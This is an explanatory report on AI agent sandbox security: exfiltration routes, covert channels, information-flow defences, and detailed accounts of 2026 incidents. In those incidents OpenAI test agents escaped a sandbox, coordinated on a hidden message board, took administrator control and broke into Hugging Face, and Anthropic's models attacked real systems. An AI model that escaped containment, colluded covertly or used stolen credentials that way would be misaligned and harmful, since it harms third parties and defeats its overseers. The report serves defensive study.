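In October 2026 the security company AIR reported that data could leave Vercel's sandbox through an approved server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) attributes the weakness to how servers handle digital certificates. A specially made certificate could cause the approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass information to it. Vercel's firewall relied on data going no further than the approved server. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so the firewall had no forbidden connection to block.

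AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel told AIR it needed time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness but couldn't rule it out. The weakness is probably harder to fix than the flaws in Claude Code because the approved server is not part of the sandbox. A sandbox with no approved destinations would not have this problem.

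### Transitive reach

The Vercel weakness is an example of transitive reach, which is access gained through a permitted service that can itself contact things the sandbox cannot. Package servers can create it too. Many companies run their own package server, which downloads libraries from public registries and keeps copies, so that the sandbox never has to contact the internet itself:

**sandbox → package server → internet**

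The sandbox's policy controls only the connection between the sandbox and the package server. The server has its own internet connection for downloading new libraries. If code in the sandbox can make the server fetch any address, the sandbox effectively has internet access, even though its firewall is working and its allowlist has only one entry. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) warns that code that takes over an allowed destination can reach everything that destination can reach. OpenAI's models left a test environment through a package server in July 2026.

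GitLab's main remedy is to let the package server contact only the registries it serves, so that taking it over no longer gives access to the whole internet. GitLab also recommends blocking functions that aren't needed to download libraries, such as server administration. Normal traffic to a package server consists mostly of short connections and small downloads, so an operator can set alerts for long connections or large outward transfers. If untrusted code can contact an internal service, GitLab advises protecting that service as though it were open to the internet.

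For each service on an allowlist, the developer therefore has to find out which systems it can contact, and which systems those can contact in turn. A company can do this for its own package server, but usually not for a public service such as GitHub. Allowing a public service therefore usually means accepting that the company can't determine everything the agent could reach through it.

### Why agents get network access

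Operators accept these risks because an agent without network access often can't finish its work. To repair the billing program, the agent might need to download a library, search the web for an unfamiliar error message, or read the customer's complaint through a connector such as an MCP server.

Claude Code's MCP servers run outside its command sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation, so blocking network access for sandboxed commands doesn't stop an MCP server from sending customer records to the service it connects to.

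Remote connectors are particularly hard to assess because their operators can change them after the user has approved them. Even a trustworthy connector can return a document with hidden instructions. If those instructions lead the agent to send data out, the log will show only a successful, authorised request, so Anthropic prefers to inspect what connectors return before the model reads it.

The operator can often avoid giving the agent live network access for package installation by downloading the libraries beforehand. Saved web pages can similarly replace some searches. The agent can read these cached copies without sending anything to the servers they came from. However, the operator has to anticipate what the agent will need, and the copies may be out of date.

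| Option | What it permits | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No network | Work with files and programs already in the sandbox | Direct contact with outside servers, including name lookups | The agent can damage the project |
| Cached content | The same, plus the use of saved libraries and pages | The same | Saved material may contain malicious code or hidden instructions |
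| Allowlist | Live downloads and the use of chosen services | Direct connections to all other destinations | Data can leave through anything the chosen services can do or contact |

This comparison assumes that each limit works as intended. It also leaves out the harness and any tools that run outside the sandbox.

Operators can combine the options by changing the policy during a task. In Cloudflare's example, the sandbox may contact GitHub and a package registry while it installs libraries, and the operator then blocks its web traffic. Vercel's firewall supports the same approach and can also block DNS lookups.

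It also matters when the customer records enter the sandbox, because installing a library often runs code that came with it. One of Vercel's examples installs packages and then downloads a dataset, both with unrestricted internet access, before cutting off the network. A malicious package could leave a program running that sends the dataset out before the network closes. For the billing program, the developer can avoid this by installing the libraries, cutting off the network, and only then copying in the records from the host.

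## Leaks through channels that have to stay open

If the developer cuts off the sandbox's network before copying in the customer records, the agent's commands can't send the records to an outside server. Two other routes out of the laptop stay open because the agent can't work without them. Whatever the model reads goes to the computer that runs the model, and the model's answer goes to a user or another program.

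### What the model reads and writes

If a failing test prints the customer record that crashes the billing program, the harness sends that record to the model's provider over its own connection, and sends it again with every later step. The record's safety then depends on how long the provider keeps it and who can read it there.

A model that runs on the laptop avoids this, but it must have public weights and be small enough for the machine, which rules out the strongest models. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a compromise based on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which one model plans the work and another reads the data. Reading is easier than planning, so a small local model could do it, while a stronger model in the cloud receives only the user's request. This works for tasks that the cloud model can plan without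 seeing the data, such as summarising an email, but less well for debugging, where the next step usually depends on the last error message.

Hardware-protected virtual machines protect records only while the records are inside them. Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in such machines, but the agent still sends its text to a model elsewhere. To protect the records there, the provider would have to run the model in protected hardware too and let customers check a signed measurement of the software before sending anything. The provider's staff then couldn't read the records from the machine's memory. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that this measurement doesn't prove the software has stayed uncompromised since it started.

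The model's answer is a risk mainly because of what happens after it leaves the harness. An answer can include an image address that contains stolen data, and the program that displays the answer may fetch the image automatically. The request, with the data in it, then comes from the user's own browser, outside any sandbox. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found ways to steal data through the model, and says that vendors usually responded by closing the route the data took. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 EchoLeak attack, in which malicious emails could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

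A harness can reduce this risk by displaying answers as plain text, but that doesn't help if a script posts the agent's summary to a public web page. A 256-bit key is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal, and a model could also hide it in an ordinary-looking paragraph through its choice of words.

### Covert channels and their capacity

Lampson's example of a covert channel was a program that signals to an outsider through its effect on the system's load. US military standards from the 1980s distinguished storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes something the receiver can check, such as whether a file exists. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes.

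An agent can leak information through any choice that an outsider can observe. A choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so an agent that picks one of 16 permitted libraries to download can send up to 4 bits to whoever runs the library server. Sixty-four such downloads could carry a 256-bit key. Closing this channel would mean taking away the choice of libraries, which the agent needs. The sandbox's operator can instead limit how fast information leaves, for example by delaying requests or capping their number.

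The time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by the capacity of the channel:

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 1,000 bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | About 4 minutes | About a quarter of a second |
| A one-megabyte spreadsheet | 8 million | About 93 days | About 2 hours |
| A one-gigabyte database | 8 billion | About 250 years | About 93 days |

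A limit of 1,000 bits per second protects a gigabyte database reasonably well, since leaking all of it would take three months and someone could notice in that time. Even a limit of 1 bit per second hardly protects the cloud key, which is another reason to keep the key out of the sandbox. The customer records are in between, but an attacker may not want all of them. A 16-digit card number is about 53 bits, so it would leak in less than a minute at 1 bit per second.

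These times assume a perfect channel and data that the sender can't compress. Noise would slow the leak, but compression would speed it up, and customer records compress well. The limit also has to cover all channels together, because ten channels at 1 bit per second carry 10 bits per second in total.

Some channels are in the hardware, where limits on network requests have no effect. Even in Airlock, the agent could signal to a hostile host by competing with it for shared parts of the processor. Abdollahi and colleagues write that incident reviews have shown agents getting around isolation through covert channels. But a hardware channel needs a receiver, so it would not work on a laptop with no hostile program outside the sandbox to measure the signal.

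### Noninterference

A stricter goal than limiting the leak is to have no leak at all. Goguen and Meseguer gave this goal its standard form, noninterference, in 1982. Write *O*(*s*, *p*) for everything an outsider can observe when a program runs with secret data *s* and public input *p*. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every *p* and every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

*O*(*s*₁, *p*) = *O*(*s*₂, *p*).

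Changing only the secret doesn't change what the outsider observes. If the agent would send the same messages at the same times for any possible spreadsheet, the outsider can't learn anything about the real one from them.

The definition compares two runs, but a monitor observes only the current one. Suppose a program starts with a public note that reads "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. A monitor that labels data as it moves will mark the note as secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program changes nothing and the note stays public, but anyone who reads "yes" can tell that the balance is high. The monitor misses this leak because it results from a step the program skipped. To catch it, the monitor would have to determine what the program would have done with a different balance.

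In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found this gap in CaMeL, which tracks where data came from while a plan runs. They also found a leak in how CaMeL retries failed plans. Whether its policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and each such failure reveals at most one bit. Most systems of this kind tolerate a one-bit leak, but because CaMeL doesn't track the retries, an attacker could use them to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

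Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that closes both gaps. It blocks changes to public data inside a branch that depends on a secret, which stops harmful runs but also some harmless ones. Its labels also cover the conversation with the model and any code the model writes. They proved the language's guarantee in Lean, where a computer checks every step of a proof, and the proof is about the same program that calls the model.

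Their guarantee is slightly weaker than noninterference, because whether a run finishes may still depend on the secret. Models' answers also vary randomly, so the guarantee compares how likely each observable result is under two different secrets. It measures the gap by statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the agent fails to finish with probability *d*₁ for one secret and *d*₂ for the other, this distance is at most (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2. For example, if an agent fails to finish 2% of the time with one spreadsheet and 4% with another, the distance is at most 0.03.

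### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control is the practical version of this idea. The software attaches labels to data, passes them on to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind. One label lists who may read an item, and another records whether it came from a trusted source. When the software combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result counts as untrusted if either item was.

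CaMeL's labels also record sources and readers. Its planning model never reads untrusted data. It turns the user's request into a short program, which a special interpreter runs while tracking the labels. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. Willison had proposed this pair of models in 2023. CaMeL's designers noticed that the pair alone isn't enough, because an attacker could trick the quarantined model into extracting the wrong email address, and the program would then send the document to the wrong person. The label checks are meant to catch this.

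Suppose the developer asks an office agent to send Priya, a colleague in billing, a summary of a customer's complaint together with the customer's account record.

1. The planning model reads only this request. It writes a program that fetches the complaint, looks up the record, has the quarantined model summarise both, and sends the summary to Priya.
2. The interpreter fetches the complaint and labels it as untrusted, with the developer, Priya and the customer as its readers. It labels the record as trusted, with only the developer and Priya as readers.
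3. The quarantined model writes the summary. The summary inherits the label "untrusted" from the complaint, and its readers are the two people on both lists, the developer and Priya.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the recipient. Priya's name came from the developer's request and is on the list of readers, so the message goes out.

If the complaint contains a hidden instruction to send the record to an outside address, the planning model never receives that instruction. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write a misleading summary, which still goes only to Priya. If the developer had asked the agent to reply to whatever address the complaint gave, the interpreter would have blocked the reply, because the address came from an untrusted source and its owner isn't among the record's readers. It would also have blocked a legitimate reply to the customer that quoted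 the record, unless the developer approved it.

FIDES lets its planner adapt more during a task. It shows the planner trusted results and hides untrusted ones in named variables, which the planner can pass to tools without reading. The planner may open a variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data, and the policy may block its later tool calls. The planner can also query the quarantined model for a yes/no answer, such as whether the complaint requests a refund. The policy can be less strict about this answer, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit.

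FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues, enforces explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from being copied into public places but doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. Its guarantee also doesn't cover timing or the length of network messages. Costa and colleagues chose not to enforce noninterference, which they argue would amount to forbidding every publicly visible tool call after the agent had read anything secret.

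The labels work better for narrow tools than for a coding agent's command line. FIDES labels a tool's result according to everything the tool might have read. The result of reading one email gets a precise label, but the output of a shell command that can read the whole laptop would have to get the most restrictive label of any file on it. Unless a sandbox also limits which files the command can read, nearly all its output would be treated as secret.

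### What the labels prevent and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections. The table shows the number of successful attacks, excluding those they judged the benchmark had miscounted, and the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
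| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, so the zeros show that the checks work when the labels are right, but don't measure how well people would label real data. The drop in completed tasks is large, although part of it occurs because the model handles variables poorly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

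Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, tells the planner which calls the policy will refuse so that it can plan around them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons undervalued label checks. Real agents often ask a person to approve risky actions, so a fair comparison should measure how much an agent can do without asking. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of a single action. If an email lists ten chores, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each chore. But if the user approves the email without reading it, its author gets a lot of control over the agent.

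Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In later tests, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

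CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In a test in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database and another to send the results to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator put text from the database into its message to the sending agent, but the text lost its labels when it passed between them, and the sending agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. A hidden instruction in the database therefore became part of that agent's plan, and it also sent the data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels on the data.

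They then tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. Most of the improvement came from older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The fix lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. All these figures are for CaMeL without its rules about who may receive data, so they measure only how well it protects the plan.

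Because CaMeL writes its plan as a program, software can inspect the plan before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that follows every branch of the plan, including those a particular run would skip. It can confirm that a plan always closes any support ticket it opens. A monitor that only blocks bad steps can't guarantee this. If a plan fails the check, the checker returns an example of what would go wrong so that the model can fix the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

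Labels can also miss the influence of untrusted text. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that such text may affect an agent by changing a decision or by staying in its memory until a later session, even if the agent never copies it. Their system, NeuroTaint, detected this influence much better than a FIDES-style tracker in 400 test scenarios. But it analyses an agent's activity afterwards, so it is more useful for investigating leaks than for stopping them. Existing label-tracking methods also slow agents down considerably, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

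### Avoiding the dangerous combination

A developer can get some of the same protection without labels. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the private data and send it out. Willison advises users never to combine them, because nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore instructions in the material it reads. In the GitHub incident of 2025, a single add-on supplied all three, and a message in a public project led an agent to publish private ones.

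Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three of Meta's properties, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta's version is stricter than Willison's because it covers changes the agent makes as well as messages it sends. An agent that reads a customer's complaint, opens the customer records and edits the billing program has all three of Meta's properties even with the network off, but it would be safe under Willison's version.

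To follow Meta's rule without supervising the agent, the developer has to give something up. If the agent is kept away from untrusted text, it can't read the complaint or search the web for an error message. Replacing the records with invented ones works only if the program still crashes on them. An agent that can't change anything can suggest a repair but not make one. Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it might search the web, then lose its outside connections before it gets access to internal systems. Installing the billing program's libraries before copying in the records follows the same pattern.

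Meta's fallback, human supervision, is weak if people approve nearly everything, and Meta warns that a user may confirm a request blindly. Ruling out one of the properties is also hard, because a web search sends text out as well as bringing text in, and a company's own documents may contain text from a stranger's email.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, writing as simonw, also objected that Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it takes untrusted input and can change things but has no private data. An attacker could still use such an agent to do damage, for instance by having it delete or corrupt the files it is working on. Willison conceded that making an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

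### When the problem starts in the model

Both rules address attacks that begin with someone else's text. An agent that reads only trusted material satisfies Meta's rule even if it can access and change a company's live systems. The rule offers no protection if the model misunderstands the request or goes further than anyone wanted. Meta lists mistakes by the agent and excessive privileges among the problems its rule doesn't solve. Chhabra and colleagues cite research at Anthropic in which models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage to achieve a goal.

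Information flow control has a similar gap. CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Prudentia's policy allows a message if its recipients are allowed to read the data or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. A planner that has read nothing untrusted is in a trusted context, so the policy allows it to send the customer records even if it has chosen the wrong recipient by mistake. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns against relying on a model as a trusted part of a security system, partly because an agent may try to evade the policy to score well on its task.

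A developer can close much of this gap by requiring both conditions, so that no message goes to anyone outside the data's list of readers. Like a file or network limit, this check doesn't depend on the model's motive. It would block more legitimate messages, and someone would have to keep the lists correct. A planner that had read the records could still reveal a little through the order of its permitted calls. CaMeL's planner has less to reveal because it never reads the records, but the quarantined model does, and the text it writes may be part of a message that the policy allows.

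## The OpenAI sandbox failure of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this; they were trying to do well on a test. The incident is therefore directly relevant to the argument that a sandbox contains a model regardless of what the model does. Most of the public account comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August.

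### The intended design

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container, with a command line and other tools, and controlled network access separately. Some runs could read web pages through a supervised cache, while others could only install software. The incident centred on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. ExploitGym's containers had no direct internet access. They got software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog server program that OpenAI hosted on its research network. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages. Many runs shared this server and logged in with the same credential.

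Each part of the design relied on an assumption. The containers would keep runs apart as long as agents couldn't break out of them and had no shared place to leave data. The block on outbound traffic would keep agents offline as long as they had no other way to send requests. Access to the package server was safe only if its software had no flaws that would let agents do more than get packages. The shared credential was harmless if it permitted only downloads.

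### From a missing file to control of the server

On May 8 an agent in training got a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open. It tried to get online through the package server and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, wrote a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. The shared credential let them write to the server as well as download from it, so they didn't need a software flaw to do this.

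By May 26, agents had used information from the board to find a flaw that made the server send requests to the internet for them. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run misused the web cache. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and used them to create a repository there and set up a relay for further requests.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled the later outage didn't know about the board or why it mattered. On June 11, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI started training a new, highly persistent model with access to the same server. This model, which later did most of the damage, could therefore use what earlier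 agents had left there.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. Three days later they were running their own commands on the server. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and the responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

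The agents' traffic overloaded the server on July 4. An investigation then found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked access to the flawed functions. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

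### Two weeks in July

At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet after finding another previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt server. Later that day they started a new message board, this time putting the messages in folder names.

On July 9, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine hosting their containers. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's block on outbound connections stopped it, so it went through the package server instead.

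The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between July 11 and 13, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its servers. They gained root access to at least one machine and administrator-level control of one cluster (a group of machines managed together). They also downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after running their first commands on a single server, they had high-level access across several clusters. Their relay was an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet.

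Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile the agents had taken over the package server again. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the server's accounts, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys. They also broke out of the server's container through a publicly known Linux kernel flaw and used their new access to become administrators of an OpenAI research cluster.

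OpenAI linked its sandbox failure to the attack on Hugging Face on July 20. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already cancelled two while responding to the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

### What failed

The agents got out through the package server, because the outbound block covered connections from the containers but not from the server itself. The repair in early July closed the flaw that had given agents administrator access, but the server was still shared by many runs and connected to the internet, so the next flaw had much the same result.

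The server was part of the trusted computing base because it stood between the agents and the internet. Artifactory is a general-purpose product, not the small, fully analysed program that Anderson wanted in that position, and the agents found several flaws in it that JFrog hadn't known about. The shared credential also gave many runs more access than they needed. Removing it in July was sensible, but it didn't prevent the new message board, because the rebuilt server accepted some requests without a credential.

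Isolation between runs failed even while the containers were intact. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Once agents could read one another's notes, they could all use a flaw that one of them had found, including agents that started later. On July 19, a different internal model in a separate run found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server, and used it to gain administrator access again.

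OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the activity, in late May, on June 27 and after the outage. It may also have been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by The Stack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring and points out that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. Monitoring had picked up earlier activity, but the people who saw it either didn't recognise what it meant or decided to let the test continue.

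### What held

On July 9, the outbound block stopped an agent that already had root access to its virtual machine. This is the best evidence in the incident that a simple network rule, enforced outside the agent's machine, can stop a very capable model. The package server also worked for a while, blocking the first attempt to get online in May and, after the rebuild, three more on July 6.

Some limits outside OpenAI also held. One agent had the credentials of a Hugging Face production machine, but Hugging Face's permissions kept it from listing the rest of the cluster or reading the cluster's secrets. Modal confirmed that the agents had compromised only its customer's application, not its platform.

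OpenAI writes that the incident did not affect its customers' data or the function and availability of its products. It doesn't attribute this to any particular control. The separation between research and customer systems probably helped, but it's hard to say how much, since the agents were mostly focused on their test and may never have seriously tried to reach customer data.

### Why the agents pressed on

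Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI had also given the agents very large reasoning budgets, some far beyond what its customers can buy. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. The main model had been trained to be persistent, and it rarely gave up on a task.

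Training had probably also taught the model to look for ways around obstacles. When tools or files were missing during training, some agents searched their environment for another route, and they earned a reward if they completed the task that way. OpenAI found that this probing increased over one of the model's training runs. Faulty training tasks, like the spreadsheet with unreachable links, may therefore have helped to produce the behaviour that the sandbox later had to contain.

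The models also ran without the instructions and automatic checks that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's later tests suggest that these would have made attacks on infrastructure much rarer. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt. Some agents that found the board read about the attack, called it unethical in their reasoning and declined to take part.

### The outside inquiry

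Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

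OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small percentage. But of the 533 active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. At this scale, even if most agents never look for a way out, a few that do can open a route for the rest when the runs aren't properly separated.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents in the attack were mainly looking for information about how the test would be scored. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it had said that the models went to Hugging Face for the test's solutions.

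The inquiry had considerable limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, and nearly all their data covered July 7 to 13, which leaves out the training in May and June and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster. They had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't query the main model. Because there was so much text, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they mark.

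The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, which is its most important limit for the question of containment. It also did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but the public account of how the sandbox failed still comes largely from OpenAI.

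### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's repairs correspond fairly closely to the premises that had failed.

| Premise | What broke it | OpenAI's change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent can't take over the machine under its container | Agents gained root access to the surrounding virtual machine | Research sandboxes must run in microVMs |
| Agents can't reach the internet except through the outbound block | The package server sent requests for them | Separate network limits at the sandbox and at the cluster, and no direct or transitive internet access for high-risk runs |
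| Agents can only download packages from the server | Flaws and broad permissions let them do more | OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes |
| Runs have no common place to leave data | Agents wrote messages on the package server | The same removal, and tighter limits on any other service that the sandboxes share |
| Agents can't change the network limits | On July 19 agents opened new public entry points to part of the research network | Controls to stop sandboxes and compromised services from changing their own limits |
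| Someone acts on warning signs | Staff let the test continue | Automatic monitoring of models' reasoning, and a rule to pause the activity if staff can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |

Removing the package server probably matters most. A second network layer would not have helped in July if it had also let the server's own traffic through. The microVMs help protect against kernel flaws, but they wouldn't have blocked the route through the server either.

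On September 20, soon after the new arrangements began, an internal model got limited internet access because OpenAI had misconfigured name lookups. AWS had left the same kind of gap in its sandbox. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes. The automatic stop didn't work, and a person ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI responded much faster than in July, but it should already have blocked the lookups. It then restricted them at two independent layers.

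After this failure, OpenAI paused its frontier training and had teams of its own agents attack copies of its research environment. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than finding no route at all. The agents also found ways to escape virtual machines, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they communicated through the timing of a processor's cache, a covert channel in the hardware. OpenAI fixed the flaws, added monitoring for this kind of communication and restarted training on October 1. According to Diario TI, outside evaluators caution that they haven't verified all the fixes.

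OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement an "offline world", a stored copy of web material in which agents can still practise searching and browsing.

### Did sandboxing fail, or only this sandbox?

Commentators disagree about what the incident implies. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that containers don't contain agents, because kernels have flaws and agents are already good at combining several flaws in one attack. A post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls the escape a preview of what will happen as models become more capable.

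Others argue the opposite, that OpenAI built this sandbox badly. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, argues that events would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary".

The critics of OpenAI's design have the better case on the network failure. The argument for sandboxing depends on the policy allowing only what its author intended, and this policy allowed access to a shared server with its own internet connection. Anyone who mapped the network could have noticed that before the first agent ran, and could also have checked whether the shared credential allowed writing. OpenAI's decision to do without the server supports Keirstead's point, although the company says its changes as a whole have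 caused significant costs and delays.

Calling the sandbox "badly built" explains little, because any sandbox that fails has by definition broken one of the conditions it depends on. The explanation helps operators only if they can tell beforehand whether those conditions hold. OpenAI says it had tested and validated this sandbox, but no review of its configuration would have revealed flaws that Artifactory's own developer didn't know about. In September, when OpenAI was already working hard on containment, a model got out again because of a setting.

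Patching can't fix flaws that nobody has found yet, but operators can still limit the damage from them. If the package server had held a stock of packages and had no internet connection, agents that took it over would have gained a message board and a foothold in the research network, but no direct route from there to Hugging Face. The protection would have been incomplete, since the agents later moved from the server to the machine beneath it and on through the cluster. For that step they used the public kernel flaw, which OpenAI could perhaps have patched in time.

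## Checking that a sandbox is sealed

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that should have been offline. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests, supplied the test environments, which were left online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret text. In the most serious case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, a model attacked the real company, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production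 data.

### What the review found and missed

Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it could reach at first had noticed the break-ins when they happened. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own sandbox failure on July 21. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by July 24.

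The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have got online. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This is the rate of break-ins, so it doesn't show how many of the environments were online.

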